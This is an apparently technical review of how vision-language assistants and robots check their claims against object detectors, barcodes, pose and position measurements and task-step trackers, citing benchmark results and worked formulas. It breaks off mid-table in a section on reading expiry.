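The "undecided" verdict matters because a detector can miss an object that is small, partly hidden or outside the frame. The lack of a detection box is much stronger evidence that a sofa is absent than that a pill is. *MRAG-Suite* (2025), a system for testing answers based on retrieved images and documents, also uses three verdicts. It counts a claim as supported if any piece of evidence supports it, even if another piece contradicts it. That rule would be dangerous for the bottles, because a claim based on a label misread in one blurred frame would count as supported even if a clear label in the next frame contradicted it.

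A box that a detector scores at 0.4 doesn't necessarily have a 40% chance of being right, and changing the prompt from "spoon" to "a photo of a spoon" can change the score. A developer therefore has to set the threshold using pictures like those the assistant will receive. One method is to collect pictures with known contents and choose the threshold that keeps, say, 90% of true mentions. The check should then remove roughly 10% of true mentions in similar pictures.

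Another method, from *CLOSE* (Wang and Lai, 2026), needs no labelled pictures. It ranks each object mention against earlier ones by its risk of being false, and refuses a fixed share, such as the riskiest 20%. This suited the two models tested most fully, LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B, where about 26% of object mentions were false, but it would suit a more accurate model poorly. Hsu and colleagues found that only 6.6% of the objects asserted by Qwen2.5-VL-7B were absent. If a check refused 20% of that model's claims, at least two thirds of the refusals would be mistakes.

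### Woodpecker and the limits of the detector

*Woodpecker* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2023) is an early version of this procedure. GPT-3.5 extracts the main objects from an answer and writes questions about them. The detector Grounding DINO checks whether each object is present and how many there are, and a visual question-answering model, BLIP-2, answers questions about colours, positions and actions. Woodpecker turns the results into a list of statements about the picture, which GPT-3.5 uses to correct the answer and add the coordinates of the objects' bounding boxes.

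The researchers tested Woodpecker on POPE, the benchmark of yes-or-no questions about whether an object is in a picture. In the easiest version, they asked 300 questions, half about objects that were present. Their percentages correspond to these numbers of errors:

| Model | False "yes", before → after | Real objects missed, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 18 → 5 | 24 → 32 |
| Otter | 70 → 8 | 13 → 32 |
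| mPLUG-Owl | 106 → 8 | 8 → 33 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 38 → 10 | 98 → 34 |

The models made very different numbers of errors before the correction but almost the same number after it, because Woodpecker had in effect replaced their answers with the detector's. mPLUG-Owl's accuracy rose from 62.0% to 86.3%, but LLaVA was already nearly as accurate as the detector and gained less than two points. If a model is better than its detector at finding objects, replacing its answers with the detector's will make the assistant less accurate.

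Woodpecker helped less with free-form descriptions. In a comparison of methods for LLaVA-1.5 in Yang and colleagues' paper on attention patterns, it cut the share of captions with an invented object from 50.0% to 45.8%. On AMBER, another captioning benchmark, it also lowered the share of real objects that the captions mentioned, from 51.0% to 48.9%.

### Asking the detector four times

A detector can give a high score to a patch of background that happens to match the query. Semantic-Spatial Agreement Verification, published in September 2026, tries to catch this by asking for the same object in four ways, such as "spoon" and "a photo of spoon". If a spoon is there, all four queries should find it in the same place. Ren, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic-Spatial Agreement Verification for Mitigating Object Hallucination in Multimodal Large Language Models*, combine two scores:

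match score = average of the best box's score for each of the four queries

location score = *ρ* × *u* × *d*

final score = √(match score × location score)

The program groups the four best boxes by how much they overlap. *ρ* is the share of queries whose best box falls in the largest group, and *u* is the average overlap within that group. *d* measures how far each best box outscores the runner-up, from 0.5 for a tie to nearly 1.

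Suppose the match score for a spoon is 0.35. All four boxes fall on the same spot, with *u* = 0.9 and *d* = 0.8, so the location score is 0.72 and the final score is √(0.35 × 0.72) = 0.50. Now suppose the query is "bottle", with the same match score, and the picture contains two bottles. Two boxes fall on the left bottle and two on the right. *ρ* falls to 0.5 and *d* to perhaps 0.55, which gives a location score of 0.25 and a final score of 0.29. With a threshold of 0.4, the program would keep the spoon but delete the bottle, even though there are two in the picture. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that the method is weak on repeated objects, and on small or partly hidden ones.

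They tested the method on three older models, using the detector OWL-ViT. These are the shares of 500 captions that contained an invented object:

| Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 49.4% | 32.8% |
| mPLUG-Owl2 | 60.0% | 36.0% |
| MiniGPT-4 13B | 32.0% | 19.4% |

(The paper describes these as shares of sentences, but every value is a multiple of one five-hundredth, so they appear to count whole captions.)

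When the researchers instead deleted the same number of LLaVA-1.5's claims at random, 43.4% of captions still contained an invented object, so the method was mostly choosing the right claims to delete. But it also deleted at least 53 true claims, since it rejected 464 and the captions contained only 373 clearly false claims and 38 unclear ones. Checking added 0.37 seconds per picture to the 2.36 seconds LLaVA-1.5 took to write a caption, an increase of 15.9%.

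Most of the benefit came from consulting a detector at all. On a difficult part of POPE, a single query raised LLaVA-1.5's accuracy from 77.7% to 80.2%. Averaging four queries raised it to 80.5%, and adding the location score raised it to 82.0%. Adding the location score barely changed the share of captions with an invented object (33.0% to 32.8%), but it reduced the share of mentioned objects that were invented from 8.8% to 8.2%.

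For yes-or-no questions, the method adjusts the model's preference for "yes" or "no" instead of overruling it. With the detector, LLaVA-1.5's average accuracy rose from 79.9% to 83.1% when the absent objects in the questions were ones that often appear in similar scenes, a case where the language prior was misleading the model. Accuracy fell from 90.3% to 88.5% when the absent objects were random and the model was already doing well.

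### Checking while the model writes

Removing an object from a finished answer can leave a gap, and the surrounding sentences may still assume the object is there. Verifier-Guided Decoding (Yang et al., July 2026) instead checks objects while the model is still writing. When the model names an object, a classifier uses the model's attention patterns to estimate whether the picture supports the word. If the risk that it doesn't is too high, the program goes back to just before the word, blocks it and its synonyms, and lets the model continue.

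This method doesn't use an object detector, so its evidence comes from the same system that made the mistake. The results on AMBER, with a threshold set to keep 90% of true mentions, varied by model:

| Model | Invented objects among mentions | Real objects covered |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 7.8% → 4.4% | 51.0% → 50.8% |
| Shikra-7B | 11.4% → 4.3% | 51.1% → 47.4% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 7.4% → 1.9% | 68.4% → 55.6% |

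The check barely reduced LLaVA-1.5's coverage of real objects, but it cut coverage by nearly a fifth for Qwen2-VL, the most capable of the three models. It also reduced hallucination less on a different set of 4,500 pictures, where the share of LLaVA-1.5's captions that named an object known to be absent fell from 8.9% to 7.9%. The program left 85% of those captions unchanged but still took 1.61 times as long on average.

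Wang and Lai also intervene during writing, but they question the model itself first. Each time it names a new object, they send it a separate query with only the picture and a question such as "Is there a spoon in this image?" The model answered "no" for 44% to 62% of the objects it had invented, depending on the model and the pictures. For the rest, it repeated its mistake, often with as much confidence as it had about real objects. To catch some of these mistakes, their method, CLOSE, adds a second score from the model's internal signals.

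When the program rejected 20% of mentions, the share of LLaVA-1.5's captions with an invented object fell from 50.0% to 29.2%, and the captions lost 50 of 1,232 real objects. For the newer Qwen3-VL-8B, the share fell from 57.8% to 31.8%, with 47 of 1,212 real objects lost. When the program rejected 35% of mentions, Qwen3-VL-8B's captions lost 189 real objects, while the share with an invented object fell only to 24.4%. Some of the remaining invented objects were scoring errors, because the scoring program counts the colour orange as a fruit.

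Wang and Lai also found that a model often mentions a blocked object again, using another name, a misspelling or a more specific word for it. Their program keeps a table of these variants. Any assistant that rewrites an answer has this problem, so the procedure above ends by checking the new sentence.

### Using two detectors before the answer

*Global Context or Local Detail?* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, April 2026) describes Active-Look, a system that runs the detectors before the model answers. The model lists the objects it needs to find, and two detectors, Grounding DINO and OWLv2, search for them. The system marks an object as confirmed if the detectors' boxes agree, and marks the region as suspicious and enlarges it if they disagree. The model then receives the original picture, a copy with the boxes drawn on it and the enlarged regions, with an instruction to trust what is visible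 over the detectors' labels.

On the hardest version of POPE, this raised Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy from 84.3% to 89.3%. The share of real objects it found also rose, from 83.4% to 87.9%. A check that only deletes claims can't raise that share, but enlarging a doubtful region can, because it can reveal something the model missed.

How the system combined the detectors mattered more than having two of them. With one detector, accuracy was 87.1% or 87.9%, depending on the detector. Pooling the boxes from both lowered it to 86.1%, because the false boxes from each detector added up. When the system treated a disagreement as a reason to look again, accuracy reached 89.3%.

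Captions improved less evenly. For Qwen3-VL-8B, the share of captions with an invented object fell from 40.0% to 32.0%, but coverage of real objects also fell, from 74.1% to 70.0%. InternVL2-8B improved on both measures. For LLaVA-1.5, the share of captions with an invented object fell from 53.0% to 15.0%, but invented objects fell only from 18.4% to 15.8% of all object mentions. Both figures can be true only if most of the remaining invented objects were in a few captions, so the first probably overstates the improvement.

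Wrong boxes can also mislead the model. In a separate test, Jiang and colleagues moved the boxes away from the objects a model had to count. InternVL2-8B's accuracy on simple pictures fell to 48.2%, below the 53.6% it reached with no boxes. Active-Look also took about 2.3 times as long as a normal answer, which could be noticeable in conversation.

### Checking colours and relations

The detector-based checks described so far mostly test whether objects are present. *CutPaste&Find* (2025) also checks their attributes and relations. A text parser turns "the man is wearing a black hat" into the objects "man" and "hat", the attribute "black" and the relation "wearing". Grounding DINO finds the objects, and BLIP-2 estimates whether the attribute and relation are true. The system also compares the relevant part of the picture with stored examples, such as photographs of other black hats. It returns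 a score for each part of the sentence, and another program does any rewriting.

The system's tests use statements made from benchmark questions rather than corrections to a particular model's answers, so they measure the checker alone. On the hardest version of POPE, it was right about 81.3% of statements in the full set, which is a better guide to its accuracy than the 94.7% it scored on a sample of 50 pictures. On R-Bench, which tests relations between objects, it scored 79.0% for whole pictures and 72.3% for particular objects within them, compared with 55.0% and 56.7% for Woodpecker. The system's stored examples come from Visual Genome, whose pictures overlap with the COCO collection used for POPE, so its store may include some of the test pictures.

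CutPaste&Find doesn't call any outside language model, while Woodpecker makes four such calls per sentence. That would help an assistant work offline. The paper doesn't report CutPaste&Find's delay in seconds. CutPaste&Find fails on some ordinary language. For a question about "trees without lights", it found the trees and the shopping centre but ignored the word "without".

### Comparing the methods

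LLaVA-1.5-7B is the only model on which researchers tested all the caption-correcting methods:

| Method | Captions with an invented object | Real objects covered | Time compared with no check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woodpecker | 50.0% → 45.8% | 51.0% → 48.9% (AMBER) | Not given |
| Semantic-Spatial Agreement Verification | 49.4% → 32.8% | 75.7% after the check | 1.16 times |
| Verifier-Guided Decoding | 50.0% → 34.8% | 51.0% → 50.8% (AMBER) | 1.61 times |
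| Active-Look | 53.0% → 15.0% | 67.0% → 64.9% | 2.3 times |
| CLOSE, refusing 20% | 50.0% → 29.2% | 80.1% → 77.8% | 1.18 times |

The pictures, computers and thresholds differed, so small gaps between the rows mean little. CLOSE removed slightly more invented objects than the check with OWL-ViT, a small and fairly old detector, and kept at least as many real ones. The table therefore doesn't show that an outside detector always beats a model's own second check. However, an outside detector works with a commercial model whose internal signals are hidden, and it can catch mistakes that the model would repeat when asked again.

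Developers can reduce the delay by reserving slow checks for doubtful claims. For OmniHallu, Yang, Li and colleagues trained a small model to judge claims. The system uses this model's verdict when the model is more than 85% confident and otherwise calls the full set of checkers. This cut the number of calls by 66% with little loss of accuracy.

These results come mostly from ordinary photographs, and none come from smart glasses. The scoring often covers only 80 kinds of everyday object, and the newest model tested is well behind the best models of late 2026. The check would probably help less with a model that invents fewer objects, but each real object it removed from an answer would matter just as much.

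### What presence checks cannot settle

The detector in the opening example correctly found a bottle on the left, but that didn't answer the wearer's question. A query for "cough syrup bottle" might not have helped either, since both brown bottles look like one. If they score 0.62 and 0.58, the difference may reflect the lighting, so it is a poor reason to choose one over the other. A detector also can't establish whose bottle it is. That may require a name on a pharmacy label or a record of who put the bottle there.

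*Self-Correction Can Amplify Hallucinations* (2026) describes a system that corrects captions using a list of facts that a vision-language model has extracted from the picture. Replacing this list with the output of Grounding DINO, an object detector, raised the share of captions containing invented objects only slightly, from 5.0% to 5.5%. But the captions matched the reference descriptions less well, because the detector's output had no colours, relations or counts.

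Reading a label needs a separate checker, so *HalluScope* (2026), a system for diagnosing hallucinations, lists errors in reading text separately from errors in identifying objects. A text recogniser can use the detector's bounding box to crop each bottle from the full-size photograph, then read the label. The assistant then compares the label's words with the claim.

The comparison should be stricter for numbers than for names. "Couqh syrup" is one letter away from "cough syrup" and almost certainly means the same thing. "100 mg" is also one character away from "200 mg", but it is half the dose. A sensible rule is to accept small spelling differences in names, require an exact match for digits and units, and ask for another photograph if two readings disagree.

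Barcodes, unlike printed doses, have built-in protection against misread digits. In the common 13-digit product code, a scanner multiplies the digits alternately by 1 and 3 and adds the results. The total must be a multiple of 10. If the scanner misreads one digit by an amount *d* between 1 and 9, the total changes by *d* or 3*d*. Neither is a multiple of 10, so the scanner always detects a single wrong digit.

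The assistant then has to look up the code in a product database, which requires a picture sharp enough to read the code. The narrowest bar in a standard-size code is about a third of a millimetre wide. At a distance of 40 centimetres, it would be one and a half to two pixels wide in a photograph from a 12-megapixel camera with a 100-degree view, which is barely enough. In the 336-pixel version that some models receive, it would be about a sixth of a pixel wide. The scanner therefore has to use the original photograph, and the wearer may have to hold the package closer.

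Many medicines have a barcode only on the cardboard box, which the owner may have thrown away. A barcode also identifies the product that the manufacturer packed. If someone has poured cough syrup into an empty mouthwash bottle, the label and barcode will still identify the contents as mouthwash.

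## How are measured position, pose and task progress used to keep an answer true?

An assistant needs measurements of position, pose and task progress to say correctly which way a wearer is facing, whether an arm is bent or whether the milk is already in the bowl. A detector or a barcode scanner can identify an object but cannot establish these details. A developer can give the measurements to the model before it answers, or compare the model's draft with them afterwards.

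Suppose someone wearing smart glasses faces south and asks the way to a pharmacy to the east, which is on their left. A model that doesn't know the heading may assume they are facing north and answer "turn right". Adding "heading 180 degrees" to the prompt removes the need to guess, but the model can still answer "turn right" if it gives the heading too little weight or works out the turn incorrectly.

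Comparing the answer with measurements afterwards catches both mistakes. A short program subtracts the wearer's heading from the direction of the pharmacy, 90 − 180 = −90 degrees, which is a quarter-turn to the left. It then rejects "turn right", whatever caused the error. But the program can check a claim only if it has a measurement of what the claim describes.

Neither method helps if the compass is wrong. The model repeats the false heading, and a check that uses the same compass confirms it, because the check tests only whether the model followed the reading.

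### Supplying measurements before the answer

Qorbani, Paynabar and Moghaddam (2025), in *Teaching LLMs to See and Guide*, tested which kinds of information most help a language model answer questions about a task. They used HoloAssist, a Microsoft collection of recordings in which people wearing augmented-reality headsets do practical jobs, such as changing a circuit breaker, while a human instructor guides them. GPT-4o answered 625 questions from the wearers, using only text about the situation up to the moment of each question and no pictures.

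In the simplest version, GPT-4o had the name of the task, its approximate duration and the earlier conversation. The researchers then added the usual steps of the task, the wearer's current step, and a list of hand actions so far, such as "grab screw". With these additions, the average rating from human judges rose from 3.48 to 4.39 out of 5, and the rating from a language model judge rose from 2.69 to 4.41.

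The researchers also tested each of the four kinds of information alone. Answers based on the current step and answers based on hand actions both received median ratings of about 4 from the language-model judge. Hand actions led to fewer very poor answers and most often gave the best results. Removing them from the full set also lowered answer quality the most, probably because a list of actions since the start shows both what the wearer has done and what they are doing now, so a model can often infer the current step from it.

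The language-model judge's scores may overstate this advantage. Its instructions included the hand actions and reserved the top relevance score for answers fully grounded in the context, which favored answers that mentioned the actions. Two automatic measures of similarity to the human instructor's reply showed no improvement, although Qorbani and colleagues consider those measures too crude to detect one.

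A bigger limitation is that people labelled the steps and hand actions by watching the recordings. The study shows how much accurate context helps, but a live recogniser would make mistakes that these labels didn't contain. The study's handling of missing labels is worth copying in a live system. When the recording had no label for the current step, the prompt listed the step as unknown, so the model didn't have to interpret a gap.

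For exercise coaching, Ji, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *From 3D Pose to Prose*, built BioCoach, which turns body measurements into text for a small language model, Llama 2 7B. It works in this order:

1. A pose estimator calculates 46 joint angles and the person's body shape from each video frame.
2. A small network selects the 12 joints that matter most for the exercise, such as the knees and hips in a squat.
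3. A program finds each repetition from the peaks and troughs in a joint's angle, then stretches or shrinks it to the length of a reference repetition.
4. The program compares the angles at key moments, such as the lowest point of a squat, with the reference. It usually allows a difference of 5 to 10 degrees.
5. The language model receives the current angles and any faults as text, for example that the right knee is at 85 degrees and should be at 90.

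The model also receives the person's estimated height, weight and chest, waist and hip measurements. Another language model, Llama 3 70B, rated the resulting advice for biomechanical accuracy on a scale from 1 to 5:

| Version | Rating |
|---|---|
| BioCoach | 3.26 |
| Without the selection of joints | 3.14 |
| Without the body measurements | 3.07 |
| Without the analysis of movement | 2.04 |
| Stream-VLM, an earlier coaching model that uses video alone | 1.72 |

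The movement analysis clearly matters most. However, the researchers had rewritten the coaches' comments in the dataset to include joint names and target angles, and a model that receives angles can imitate such comments more easily. When they trained and tested BioCoach on the original comments, its general accuracy rating was 2.56, against 2.45 for Stream-VLM, and the timing of its advice was slightly worse. The measurements therefore made the advice much more specific, but there is weaker evidence that they made it more correct. The angles also come from the same video that the language model receives, so loose clothing or a hidden limb can cause errors in both the angles and the model's interpretation of the video.

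### Does the model use what it receives?

A developer can test whether a model depends on a measurement by removing it. Hou, Han and colleagues (2026), in *PoseVLN*, did this with a model that steers a simulated robot with one camera through buildings by following written directions. Every four moves, the model estimates how far the camera has travelled and turned, adds this to its previous pose estimate, and receives the new pose with the next picture. These poses are the model's own estimates, not sensor readings.

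| Version | Routes completed |
|---|---|
| Full model | 64.6% |
| Full model with all poses hidden during the test | 62.9% |
| Model trained to estimate movement but never given poses | 57.5% |
| The same model with poses added to the prompt as text | 52.4% |

Hiding the poses from the full model lowered its score by only 1.7 percentage points, or about 31 of the 1,839 routes. Leaving them out of training as well lowered it by 7.1 points. Most of the benefit therefore seems to have come from training with poses. The model may have learned to get the same information from the pictures, or it may have given the poses little weight. Removing an input can't distinguish these explanations.

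Changing the input is a more direct test. If a developer replaces "heading 180 degrees" with "heading 0 degrees" and the model still sends the wearer the same way, its answer didn't depend on the heading. The developer should use questions that the camera image alone can't settle, since a model may be right to ignore a heading that contradicts a visible landmark.

Adding poses as text made the robot perform worse, whereas a written summary of a car's motion had raised accuracy by more than 20 points in EgoDyn-Bench. EgoDyn-Bench asked directly about the motion described in the text, while the robot had to combine its pose with directions and pictures. The robot's model also had not been trained on poses in that form, and the researchers had calculated the poses from the robot's commands, assuming it carried out each one exactly. Developers can't assume that adding a measurement to the prompt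 is harmless.

Another approach makes the model's answer depend more on the measurements. Ogunleye, Abdelrahman and Lourentzou (2026), in *3D-VCD*, start with a list of the objects in a room, including each one's position and size. They make a distorted copy by swapping some of the labels and shifting some of the objects. The model processes the question with both lists, and a program combines its scores for each possible next word:

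final score = (1 + α) × score with true list − α × score with distorted list

The researchers set α to 1. Suppose the question is whether a room contains a sofa, and it doesn't. With made-up scores, the calculation might look like this:

| Answer | True list | Distorted list | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 3.0 | 3.2 | 2.8 |
| No | 2.8 | 2.2 | 3.4 |

With the true list alone, the model would have answered "yes", perhaps because most living rooms have a sofa. But its scores were closer to "no" with the true list than with the distorted one, and the formula magnifies that difference enough to change the answer.

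If the list had no effect on the model's scores, both columns would be identical and the formula would return the original scores (2 × 3.0 − 3.0 = 3.0). The method can only strengthen an influence the list already has. It would also do this when the list is wrong, for instance because a detector missed a real sofa.

The researchers tested the method on 3D-LLM, an older model that answered "yes" to almost every question about whether an object was present. The method raised its accuracy from 50.1% to 68.0% when the absent objects were chosen at random, but only from 49.9% to 54.9% when they were objects that often appear with those in the room. The published figures imply that the model still answered "yes" to about 83% of the questions about absent objects in the harder test.

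Ogunleye and colleagues also tried the method on HEAL, the benchmark of household-robot plans, where they contrasted an ordinary instruction with a misleading one instead of distorting the list. The share of object states that were false fell from 16.5% to 5.0% for Qwen 14B but rose from 9.5% to 12.4% for Llama 3 8B, although the researchers describe an improvement across models. The method increased the time per question from about 2 seconds to 2.5. It also needs the model's scores for possible next words, which developers often can't get in full from a commercial model.

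### Comparing the draft with measurements

Checking an answer against a sensor reading after the model has written it doesn't depend on how much weight the model gave that reading. The check needs a rule for how closely the two must agree, because a word like "straight" covers a range of angles and every sensor has some error. A simple rule uses three numbers. The gap is the difference between the claimed and measured values. The tolerance is how large the true difference can be before the claim becomes misleading. The margin is how far off the measurement is likely to be.

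- The measurement supports the claim if gap + margin ≤ tolerance.
- It contradicts the claim if gap − margin > tolerance.
- Otherwise, the claim is undecided.

Here are some examples with illustrative numbers:

| Claim | Measurement | Gap | Tolerance | Margin | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "You've just turned left" (90°) | Direction of travel changed by 4° to the left | 86° | 45° | 15° | Contradicted |
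| "You're outside the pharmacy" | Position estimate is 120 m from the pharmacy | 120 m | 10 m | 30 m | Contradicted |
| "You're at the northbound bus stop" | Position estimate is 8 m from that stop | 8 m | 5 m | 30 m | Undecided |
| "The mug is half a metre away" | Depth sensor reads 0.6 m | 0.1 m | 0.3 m | 0.05 m | Supported |
| "Your left arm is straight" (180°) | Elbow angle is 168° | 12° | 15° | 10° | Undecided |

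For the claim about turning, the program should compare directions of travel, since a sensor in the glasses also registers a glance to the side. It must also allow for the fact that compass headings start again at zero after 360. A change from 350 to 10 degrees is a right turn of 20 degrees, not a left turn of 340. This formula handles the jump, with right turns positive and left turns negative:

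change = ((new heading − old heading + 180) mod 360) − 180

The margin for claims about places comes from the error radius that a phone reports with its position. On Android phones, the true position should lie within this radius 68% of the time. If the errors follow a bell curve and are equally likely in every direction, the true position lies within twice the radius about 99% of the time (1 − 0.32⁴). The table uses a margin of 30 metres, which is twice an assumed reported radius of 15 metres. Reflected signals among tall buildings can make the error larger than the phone reports.

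The tolerance for the northbound bus stop is small because the southbound stop may be just across the road. A position estimate with a margin of 30 metres could not support the claim that the user is at the northbound stop, though it could rule that out if the user were half a kilometre away. A sign is better evidence, as it is for neighbouring railway platforms.

To check the mug, the program has to find it with an object detector, then use a depth sensor to get the depth at that point. It should use the median depth within the detector's box, because part of the box contains the table behind the mug. A drinking glass would be harder to check because many depth sensors measure the distance to whatever is behind transparent material.

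The detector's box also gives the direction of the mug:

angle = arctan(pixels from the middle of the picture / focal length in pixels)

If a mug is 150 pixels left of the middle of the image and the focal length is 500 pixels, the mug is 17 degrees to the left. But if the wearer has turned their head 30 degrees to the left since the camera took the picture, the mug is now 13 degrees to the right. The program has to subtract the turn that the motion sensor recorded before it checks the word "left".

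*PoseForge* (Dash and Narechania, 2026) uses measurements both before and after the language model writes. The system helps cricket coaches analyse a batter's technique from a single video. A program measures angles and distances, such as the bend of the front elbow, and grades them against ranges from a study of batting. The program calls the model for advice only if a grade is average or poor, and passes on the measured value and the grade, so the model doesn't decide whether there is a fault. In FormCoach, by contrast, models had to suggest a correction for every video and often invented one.

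When the coach accepts a suggestion, the model turns it into changes to a three-dimensional skeleton. Another program then checks that the bones keep their length and that the joints stay within human limits, which for an elbow are 8 to 176 degrees. It trims any impossible change and flags it. The program doesn't check whether the pose is good, so an elbow at 60 degrees passes even though the system's own grading rates anything below 70 as poor. PoseForge grades the corrected pose again so the coach can notice such problems. Eleven cricket experts found the system useful, but their opinions don't show how often its advice was right.

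### Movement that nobody commanded

A robot can also judge its movement from the commands it sent to its motors, but these are poor evidence of what happened, because a wheel can slip or someone can bump into the robot. In *Knocked Off Course*, Zlotnikov, Alali and Ben-Shahar (2026) tested three models that steer a simulated robot as it follows a person. They pushed the robot sideways, made it veer, or rotated it so that the person left the camera's view.

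Sudden rotations did the most harm. In runs with the largest rotation, the models lost 81%, 91% and 95% of their success in undisturbed runs. The shift in the background of the pictures showed which way the robot had turned, and a simple classifier could detect the direction of a large rotation from the models' internal signals. Yet the models' first turn after a sudden rotation was in the right direction only slightly more often than chance.

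To test whether the models used this signal, the researchers rendered a mirror image of each rotation and copied parts of the model's internal state from one version to the other. Copying the whole state at the point of decision transferred most of the effect on the robot's turn, but copying only the component that encoded the direction of rotation transferred less than 3% to 5% of it. The turn depended mainly on where the person appeared in the picture. A scripted program given the true direction found the person again more often using the same set of moves, so the robot's controls weren't the obstacle.

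This is stronger evidence than PoseVLN's removal test that a model can contain a useful value without using it. But the test would miss some ways the model might use the value, because it covered only the component that a simple classifier could read.

Zlotnikov and colleagues then retrained one of the models to write down how the robot had moved and which side the person was on before choosing an action. When they swapped "left" and "right" in these statements after a sudden rotation, the model's first turn reversed in 68% to 84% of cases. A version trained further to act on the statements succeeded 21.5 percentage points more often after a gradual rotation. Retraining on the same examples without the statements accounted for 11.7 of those points.

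Writing the movement down has another advantage, which the study didn't test. It turns a hidden estimate into a claim that a program can compare with a motion sensor before the robot acts:

uncommanded turn = measured turn − commanded turn

If the robot commanded a turn of 9 degrees to the left and the sensor recorded 40 degrees to the right, something else turned it 49 degrees to the right. The assistant should base any statement about direction on the measured 40 degrees, and should treat the 49-degree difference as a sign that its information about the scene may be out of date.

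In PoseVLN, Hou and colleagues compared the model's own pose estimates with poses calculated by adding up the robot's commands alone, using the same full model for both. On routes without collisions, the robot did slightly better with the calculated poses (69.5% against 68.2%). On the 81 routes with more than ten collisions, it reached its goal 12.3% of the time with the calculated poses and 23.5% with the estimates. In half of those calculated-pose runs, the position ended up more than ten metres off. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the calculated poses, because the researchers grouped the routes by the number of collisions in the runs that used them.

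Just as a robot can assume that a motor command was carried out, an assistant on smart glasses can assume that the wearer followed its instructions. After it tells them to turn left at a corner, they may miss the corner or stop to talk to someone. The assistant therefore needs sensor data showing that they turned before it gives directions from the new street.

### Tracking the steps of a task

Developers track task progress with a step model, a program that combines evidence about objects and actions to estimate which step a person is on and which steps they have completed.

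An early example is TIM, an augmented-reality assistant that a New York University team developed for a programme of DARPA, the US defence research agency. *ARGUS* (Castelo, Rulff and colleagues, 2023) describes TIM and a companion tool, also called ARGUS, which lets developers watch and replay what TIM's programs detect. TIM runs on Microsoft's HoloLens 2 headset and a server. An open-vocabulary detector searches for the objects in a recipe, and another program recognises actions as verb-noun pairs, such as "take toothpick".

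TIM then makes two decisions for each frame. To detect errors, it compares the objects and actions with those it expects in the current step. To decide whether the person has moved on, it uses a method similar to a hidden Markov model, which updates the probability of each step as evidence comes in:

P(step now | action) ∝ P(action | step now) × P(step now | earlier evidence)

The probabilities of actions within each step come from training recordings. Suppose a recipe has three steps: spread the filling, roll up the tortilla and secure it with toothpicks. Earlier evidence makes these steps 56%, 38% and 6% likely. The program then detects "take toothpick", which has a probability of 2% during spreading, 5% during rolling and 50% during securing. Multiplying each step's earlier probability by the probability of this action during that step, then rescaling the results to total 100%, gives about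 19%, 32% and 50%. Securing is now the most likely step, but an assistant that stated this as fact would be wrong about half the time.

The camera's field of view limits this kind of evidence. In two of the paper's examples, a wider view assembled from neighbouring frames showed a toothpick, a piece of dental floss and a jar of jelly that were outside the camera's frame at the time. If the cook picks up the toothpick outside the frame, the step model receives no evidence of it.

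A fixed sequence of steps causes another problem, because people can do many steps in a different order without making a mistake. *RegulAR* (Ye, Xu and colleagues, 2026) replaces the sequence with a dependency graph, which records the steps that must come before others. When making a candle, for instance, someone can secure the wick before or after melting the wax but has to do both before pouring.

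Before the task begins, GPT-5 converts the written instructions into a graph. It also describes what each action should look like while in progress and when complete. Every five seconds during the task, a smaller model, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, receives recent frames from the headset at one frame a second, along with the current state of the graph. It names the step and action it detects and gives the action's status. RegulAR distinguishes four kinds of error:

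- Omission: the person starts an action before completing a step it depends on.
- Modification: the person does an action in a different way, for example with a spoon instead of a fork.
- Addition: the person does something that isn't in the instructions.
- Slip: the action doesn't achieve its purpose, as when someone pours liquid into the wrong container.

The vision-language model reports modifications, additions and slips, and a program infers omissions from the graph. For example, if the model detects pouring but the graph has no record that the wick is secure, the program reports an omission. Because the program checks the model's claim against a stored record, the model doesn't have to track the order of steps. The program also rejects impossible changes, such as a completed action going back to "in progress" without an error.

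RegulAR estimates how much an error matters before it interrupts. It gives each affected action a score *r* between 0 and 1, which is higher if the action is risky to get wrong, comes early or has many later actions that depend on it. The overall impact is

impact = 1 − (1 − *r*₁) × (1 − *r*₂) × …

Two affected actions with scores of 0.3 and 0.4 give a total of 1 − 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.58. Several small problems can therefore add up to a prominent warning, but the total never exceeds 1.

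The researchers tested RegulAR with 12 people, who made microwave scrambled eggs and scented candles in a campus kitchen. Each person did one task with RegulAR and the other with a version that had the same model and instructions but no graph. The kitchen had missing or misleading ingredients, such as cocoa powder in place of pepper, to provoke mistakes. RegulAR identified the current action correctly in 90% of observations, compared with 69% without the graph. These counts follow from the percentages in the paper:

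| | With graph: found | With graph: false reports | Without graph: found | Without graph: false reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completed actions | 84 of 93 | 18 | 23 of 50 | 2 |
| Omissions | 16 of 21 | 5 | 12 of 18 | 45 |
| Modifications | 47 of 59 | 10 | 20 of 30 | 15 |
| Additions | 20 of 22 | 10 | 16 of 16 | 17 |
| Slips | 5 of 7 | 1 | 4 of 8 | 4 |

The graph helped most with omissions. With it, 16 of 21 reports of a skipped step were right, compared with 12 of 57 without it. The false reports without the graph came largely from the model treating a harmless change of order as a mistake. Tracking completed actions also helped in practice, since the version without a graph repeatedly told one participant to add milk that was already in the bowl, and the eggs ended up too thin.

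With the graph, the system found far more of the completed actions, but it also more often marked unfinished actions as complete, which is a serious error for an assistant. Of the 102 actions RegulAR marked complete, 18 were unfinished (about 18%), compared with 2 of 25 (8%) without the graph. Meta's glasses made the same mistake on stage about the steak sauce. The error can also last, because once the program marks an action complete, it normally leaves it that way. The true error rates are probably higher than those in the table, since the researchers checked an action's status only if the system had named the action correctly.

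Participants rated RegulAR higher for making errors noticeable (6.08 against 4.00 out of 7), and 10 of the 12 said they would choose it for future tasks. Six noticed delays, and some warnings came too late to be useful. Ye and colleagues say that checks every five seconds can miss short actions and a camera can't measure hidden conditions such as temperature. They also say their study is better evidence of how well supported people felt than of how well they recovered from mistakes.

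A live tracker's record contains such mistakes, unlike the human labels in the HoloAssist study. If the tracker falsely marks an action as complete, the model's answer may match the record it was given and still be wrong. A developer can reduce this risk by storing the source of each entry, such as "camera estimate" or "kitchen scale", and by requiring a second source before the assistant tells someone that a step is done.

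### When a reading expires

A correct reading can become false while the assistant is preparing its reply. One safeguard is to give every reading an expiry time, after which no claim may rely on it. A developer can estimate how long a reading stays valid from the same tolerance and margin that the comparison rules use:

lifetime = (tolerance − margin) / fastest likely rate of change

| Reading | Tolerance | Margin | Fastest likely change | Lifetime |
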